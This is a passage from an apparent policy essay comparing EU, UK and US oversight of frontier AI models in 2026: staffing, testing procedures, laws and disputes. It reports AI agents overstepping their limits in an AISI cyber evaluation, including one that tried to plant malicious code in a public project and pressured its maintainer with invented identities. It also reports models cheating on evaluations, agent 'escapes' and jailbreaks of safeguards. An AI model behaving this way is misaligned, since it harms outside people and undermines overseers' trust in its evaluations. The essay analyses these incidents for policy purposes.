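The Hugging Face attack showed how uncertain it is when the Act applies to a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI in October and was planning formal proceedings. It also mentions another possible argument, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

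Even if the courts accept the official's interpretation, the regulator would get involved only after the escape. The prospect of a fine might make companies contain their tests better, but nobody would check the containment beforehand.

There are good reasons to exempt most research. Universities and small companies run many harmless experiments, and the US gene therapy committee spent years reviewing trials that closely resembled earlier ones. Lawmakers could remove the exemption for models above the 10^25 threshold, whose developers already have to notify the Commission, and keep it for other research.

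### A small office and its first requests

The AI Office is small for the work it has to do. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models.

Outsiders think the office needs several times as many people. According to Christoph, the research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's fixed pay scales slow recruitment because AI companies pay far more, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Soares reports that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which depended on the 2027 budget, although the news agency AP reported that the office was already expanding by that number.

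METR's assessment of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks. With four people on each, the AI safety team could staff about nine such assessments at once if it did nothing else. That would almost cover the roughly 10 companies that, by the Commission's count, have the most advanced models, but it would leave nobody to handle incidents, court cases or new rules. In September 2026 the Commission was also still building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

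The office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, but they must have gone out slightly earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported them on 26 August. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about enforcing the Act on LinkedIn that weekend. Her post may explain Mondaq's later date.

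In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen later said that the safety questions went to about 10 companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

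These are sensible questions, especially the one about outside evaluators, because the office will depend on such evaluators while its own staff is small. The Commission also sent companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models. Virkkunen said that evaluation was getting harder as models advanced and that it needed expertise and enough time.

The Commission had not announced the outcome of any model review by late 2026, so the review time is still unknown. Its record with online platforms suggests that formal cases will be slow. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. But Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year.

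Political pressure could slow AI cases further. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under another digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". SaferAI was one of several organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems the best use of a small staff.

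### Why the high-risk rules were late

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses in areas such as law enforcement, are its closest equivalent to approval before sale. Developers must manage risks and meet data-quality standards, and most can certify their own compliance before selling. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in late July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

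Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act sets broad requirements and leaves the engineering detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Without the standards, companies would have had to comply before there was an agreed way to show it. According to Christoph, the Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the delay to when the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance would be ready.

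The Commission also had economic reasons for the changes. Its proposal, *Digital omnibus om kunstig intelligens*, presents them as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the burden on businesses. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Finished standards would have removed the practical argument for delay, but the political argument might have remained.

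The postponement did not affect the model rules, so the Commission still gained its powers over frontier developers on time. But the delay shows that a regulator with a law and a start date can still have to wait for committees to finish the technical documents.

### Whether the Act was out of date on arrival

Critics have plenty of evidence that the Act was out of date before anyone enforced it. The original proposal missed general-purpose models, and the final version relies on training computation. Even after the duties for models began, the European Commission described its thinking about AI agents as "only preliminary". Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

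But the broadly worded parts have aged better than the numbers. About two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, lawmakers required developers to reduce the risk of losing control of a model. They could write a duty relevant to that attack without predicting it. The Act can also be revised in several ways, some of them much faster than passing a new law.

| Tool | What it can change | Who must agree | Time |
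|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | How the Commission interprets the Act, including the 10^23 test | The Commission | No fixed period |
| Code of practice | How signatories show that they comply | The Commission, and companies that choose to sign | Less than a year after the Act entered into force for the first version |
| Delegated act | The 10^25 threshold and the measures used alongside it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object | Normally 3 to 6 months for objections, plus drafting |
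| Amending law | Anything, including the research exemption | Parliament and the member governments | About 8 months for the 2026 law |

A delegated act lets the Commission change certain details without the full legislative procedure. The Commission could use one to raise the threshold as computation becomes cheaper, or to add benchmarks that reflect what models do when they reason for longer. Verfassungsblog acknowledges the objection that this gives unelected officials more power, but replies that Parliament and the member governments can block a delegated act or withdraw the Commission's authority to make them. Giving officials this power seems acceptable for updating a number, but less so for deciding what kinds of research the law covers.

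The 2026 amendments show that the EU can also change the law fairly quickly. Besides postponing rules, they ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. In January, the Commission opened an investigation into X over such images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The ban therefore came less than a year after a prominent scandal.

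Revising a threshold takes a few months and changing the law takes about eight, much less than the 63 months the EU needed to set up the system. The Act is therefore not simply obsolete, because it can be updated. Its more serious weaknesses are the research exemption and the lack of any approval before release. The Commission cannot fix these with guidelines or a delegated act, so they would need another amending law. In early October 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had not decided whether to seek stricter regulation, partly because of the economic cost if other countries did not follow.

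## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models, often before their release. It could start work within months because it did not have to wait for a law. However, it is not a regulator, and without a law it can examine a model only if the developer agrees. The European Union wrote its law first and is still hiring the people to enforce it.

### A testing body without a law

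AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. At a summit that November, developers agreed to give it access to models before release. According to a progress report on its blog, by early February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 researchers since October and begun pre-deployment testing. Measured from the summit, set-up took about three months. This slightly understates the time needed, because the report was already the institute's third and some of the groundwork was older.

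By June 2026, the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The EU's AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety at about the same time. Several of AISI's leaders had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they knew how developers build and test models.

The voluntary arrangement had problems from the start. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

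In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and would not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This focus lets a fairly small staff concentrate on a few dangers, but other bodies have to deal with the rest.

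### From receiving a model to reporting on it

A pre-deployment test starts when a developer gives AISI access to an unreleased model, sometimes with the filters that block misuse switched off. AISI's researchers set the model tasks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. In a cyber test, an agent typically works alone through a simulated network, and the researchers repeat the test many times. They use software to search the records of what the agent did, and specialists read the important parts. Scores alone can mislead because models sometimes cheat, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The institute discusses weaknesses with the developer and publishes some of its results.

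AISI has no public timetable for these steps. Running the tasks can take only days. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber exercise 122 times, with seven models, in about four days. Reviewing one model probably takes days or weeks, but the developer decides how long before release to provide it. The public may also have to wait for the results. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September 2026. On 28 September, it reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

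Low-compute tests can underestimate a model's abilities. Testers usually cap the computing power an agent may use, and an agent that reaches the cap fails the task even if it would have solved it with twice as much. AISI found that raising the caps changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned that low-compute evaluations could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

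The number of attempts matters too. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.3, a tester who makes only one attempt has a 70% chance of seeing the model fail. The chance of seeing no success falls to about 17% with five attempts and about 3% with ten. An overseer under pressure to report sooner could therefore easily conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. AISI has tried to reduce the amount of testing needed with software that stops each test only once the estimate is precise enough.

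### What developers changed

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, in early April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second by about the end of the month, so the ability was no longer limited to one company.

Developers' clearest changes have been to safeguards. AISI's staff look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules, and work with companies to fix what they find. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. But the department was AISI's parent at the time, and the companies had their own reasons to improve, so it is hard to say how much AISI contributed. AISI still got past the safeguards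 of every system it tested. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the strength of safeguards varied widely, mostly with how much effort the company had put into them.

There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an AISI test. The tests may have influenced such decisions privately. By comparison, there is sworn testimony that OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays.

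### The 122 runs of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and traced it to agents that were acting against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In the most serious case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

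AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. The rate was higher for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took 17 of those actions in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

This is still a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Those instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since in other runs an agent went beyond its limits even though it had the instructions it needed.

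AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had "caught it and stopped it quickly", which is fair only about the response after the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and the alert came from its general network security.

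The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its own safety rules failed to keep pace even though its specialists knew better than almost anyone how fast the models were changing.

AISI then promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents could solve each task as intended. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. Revising these rules had therefore taken about two months so far, and AISI did not need anyone else's vote. It also planned an independent review by METR. It is less clear what Anthropic and OpenAI changed in their models, though both companies were helping AISI investigate. On 23 October AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

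### Losing and regaining access

In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. That July, Narayan told MPs that AISI had pre-deployment access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Less than two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, says that similar American organisations did get access and that this was the first time AISI had not been given an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

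Other evidence suggests that this was not retaliation for AISI's account of Mythos 5's behaviour, although AISI had published that account a few weeks before. AISI said in a September letter that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the model. The Indian Express cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra in this period, so any such request either came too late to affect that model or did not cover it.

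In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident about future access, but said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The dispute seems to have been short, but a gap of a month or two is long enough for a company to release a new model without a British test.

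### The law that did not arrive

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government made a similar commitment in that July's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. By mid-October 2026, 27 months later, it had not introduced a bill. The LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed the delay to competing priorities. According to Rough, a 2026 policing law lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power.

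Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, abolished the technology department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of power. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Losing staff is a serious risk for AISI because it has little to offer except its expertise.

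In September the government rejected a proposal for a last-resort power to switch off AI models in an emergency. A spokesman said that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*. This is a good objection when the danger is a foreign attacker, but a much weaker one when it is an unreliable agent that British companies or hospitals are using.

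Parliament was less patient. That month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and a single oversight body, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. On 13 October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of AI companies, then the companies, and then AISI. It published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November.

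The MPs found ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The table's second column draws partly on a summary of the recommendations, the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | Ministers decide which risks society should accept, with evidence from AISI |
| No legal power to get access to models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
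| No independent check of safety claims | A regulator that can require one |
| Weak controls on training, internal deployment and containment | Power to pause high-risk training and testing |
| No required safety evidence before release | Safety assessments with independent scrutiny |
| No duty to report incidents | Mandatory reports, including near misses |
| No power to stop a model | Power to delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
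| Few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for such releases |
| Poor liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and routes to redress |
| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company uses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill's safeguards would apply during development as well as after release, so they would cover much of what the EU's research exemption leaves out.

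### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI sent Burnham a letter on 29 November 2026, and he quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It said the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

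This was a bolder use of AISI's position than its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* a year earlier, which made no policy recommendations. Burnham responded at once by promising to seek an international agreement through the G20 group of large economies. But AI-assisted attackers had also reportedly just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thinks it took both events to get his full attention. The letter shows that a body without powers can get a warning to the head of government within a day, but it did not give AISI the right to examine any models.

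### Whether legal powers would cost cooperation

People who want to keep testing voluntary have a reasonable case. Developers give AISI privileged information and switch off safeguards for its tests. If the law required less than this, a company's lawyers might resist giving more, and the legal minimum could become all that AISI gets. Parliament would also have to define what developers must submit, including whether a requirement would cover only the base model or an agent with its tools and permissions, a question raised in eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A statute that specified this in detail could go out of date as quickly as the EU's computing thresholds.

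However, voluntary cooperation has already failed at least twice, in 2024 and with Mythos 5.1. Regulation also seems less likely to drive developers away now that OpenAI favours mandatory safety rules. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in supporting such rules. Even so, its support makes it less likely to respond to a law by refusing to work with British testers.

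A harder problem is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. If the White House told Anthropic to withhold a model, a British law could punish the company or keep the model off the UK market, but it could not make the company hand the model over. A technology executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* suggests making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. That would probably work for a popular chatbot, but it would work less well for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only a few approved partners can use.

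Supporters of a law also disagree about who should enforce it. The LabourList article proposed AISI as the regulator, while the Commons committee wants a separate one. Separation would let AISI's scientists keep working with developers without having to punish them. But if the regulator acted on AISI's findings, developers would soon treat every test as possible evidence against them, so separation might preserve less trust than the committee hopes.

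The best compromise is probably a short law that requires developers to give access to their models before release and to report incidents promptly, gives a separate regulator the power to delay a release, and leaves the content of the tests to AISI. AISI could then still change its methods in weeks, and Parliament would need to legislate only for what AISI cannot supply itself.

Delaying a release would gain only limited time. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A delay can give defenders time to prepare, but a British regulator would have little power over a foreign developer that had already published a comparable model.

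## United States executive action and state laws

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government can exercise authority over them far more easily than Britain or the European Union can. In June 2026 it cut off two of the world's most capable models with a single letter, three days after their release. Yet its official policy let developers choose whether to submit models for review. Congress had not passed a law on testing frontier models, so federal oversight depended on executive orders and agreements with companies. Some states passed their own laws.

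### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies had to describe how they protected the model's weights and what their red-team tests had found. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence.

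The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and had not finished it when President Trump took office again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The reporting rule would have given officials early information about models still in training, but no power to stop the training. Its short life shows that the main weakness of executive orders is that a new president can cancel them as easily as a predecessor issued them, without waiting for Congress.

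### The federal testing institute

The government's testing agreements with AI companies outlasted the order. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and did not cover every frontier company.

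In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its focus to national security and standards. CAISI continued testing and, in May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month, CNN (2026) found that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

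CAISI is small and unsettled. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

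CAISI's budget buys very little computing power by the standards of the companies it tests. Its annual budget would cover the AI use of one of OpenAI's heaviest-using researchers for about 14 months. Anthropic has promised the government computing power for its tests, which would help, but CAISI would not be very independent if it needed a company's computers to test that company's models.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could easily happen. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered agencies in September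 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in their communications.

### A voluntary review before release

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 on reviewing frontier models, but postponed it because he disliked parts of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him. The draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. The Next Web describes that review as mandatory, but IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes it as voluntary. The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days and was clearly voluntary.

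*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to design a process through which developers can give the government early access to advanced AI models. The agencies also had to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

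The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. If officials need longer, the order doesn't stop the developer from going ahead. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The White House did not publish it. Officials presented it to companies at a meeting on 4 August, where nobody could scan or photograph the document. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). They said that developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from various parts of the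 administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

The framework reportedly excludes open models. This is a strange omission, because a review could keep their weights out of circulation only before release, and the best open models were just months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

Five weeks after the meeting, companies still did not know how to start a review, who would conduct it or which models it covered, Axios reported on 9 September. One source said the definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one. The framework also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's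 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Some secrecy is reasonable because, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, attackers could use a detailed cyber benchmark to improve their own systems. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the deadlines, the reviewers' names and the number of models they had examined. As of mid-August, it had not said when testing would begin, and no completed review under the framework seems to be public.

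Another problem is that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes involving federally funded research centres that do not depend on AI companies for money. They could catch mistakes without publishing anything classified, and the agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that this would take extra time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

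### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented federal review of a model began after the model's release. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

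Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

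The two sides spent the next two weeks examining the evidence and safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

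This was unusually fast. CEPA says that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within 24 hours of Amazon's complaint. European officials, by comparison, had met with Anthropic several times without getting access to an earlier Mythos model. Even if time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 11% in 18 days. The pace of other reviews therefore depends only partly on how fast officials can work. Officials move much faster when they think the danger is immediate, already have a law they can use, and are dealing with a company that wants its product back.

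It is much harder to say whether they made the right decision. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and the shutdown prevented little or no harm. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and outsiders have no CAISI report to compare with its account. The earlier reviews do not settle this either, since reviewers may have missed the bypass or judged it harmless.

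The June dispute was difficult partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easily others could discover them. A jailbreak that only reproduces what weaker models can already do would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would probably have shortened the dispute, although the companies writing it might be tempted to make it lenient.

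The government also influenced OpenAI, which had received no such order. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The request was voluntary, but such a request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. OpenAI complied but said this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

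### Whether the suspension was legal

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The legal question is whether merely letting someone send prompts to an AI model counts as exporting it.

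Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether such access qualifies as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and under the department's own earlier guidance, potential access to a technology is not enough. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never sees its weights or source code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, although the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

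The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the export rules for ordinary software exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Another theory is that some individual answers contain controlled technical information. That would avoid the problem of defining release, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

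Other lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, considered its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that they exist to control things like a model with both civilian and military uses. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little reason to decide the question.

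### Transparency, accountability and stability

Supporters of strong AI oversight also criticised how the government had acted. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" and noted that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before imposing the controls. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds a lot like licensing.

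Secrecy also made it hard to rule out improper motives. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, though the order may have had no connection to it. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, but says it might also have been misguided or disproportionate. The government published no reasons, so outsiders could not tell which.

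The sudden shutdown took away tools that customers had started to rely on, and critics argued that it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. A company that passes a review before release also has less reason to cooperate next time if officials can withdraw the model three days later anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. So the dispute was mainly about what kind of control the government should have.

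Most of these faults have little to do with speed. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to publish their reasons within a few days, as far as security allows, and to defend the decision before a judge soon afterwards. The suspension would take no longer than it did in June.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After more incidents over the summer, the White House returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems found.

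Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The promise to cover training is still useful in principle, since most rules that apply when a model is released miss that stage.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case for this approach. Companies can change their methods as models change, without waiting for a regulator to rewrite a rule. Because their promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks them. This could work for a clear breach, such as never hiring an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that an auditor's tests were too easy, especially when the company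 chose the auditor. Cato also objects that companies still don't know when and on what grounds the government may intervene, which is a fair complaint after June.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that putting an intelligence chief in charge frames safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion. Consumer protection, privacy and civil rights could then get less attention.

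### Congress after the November elections

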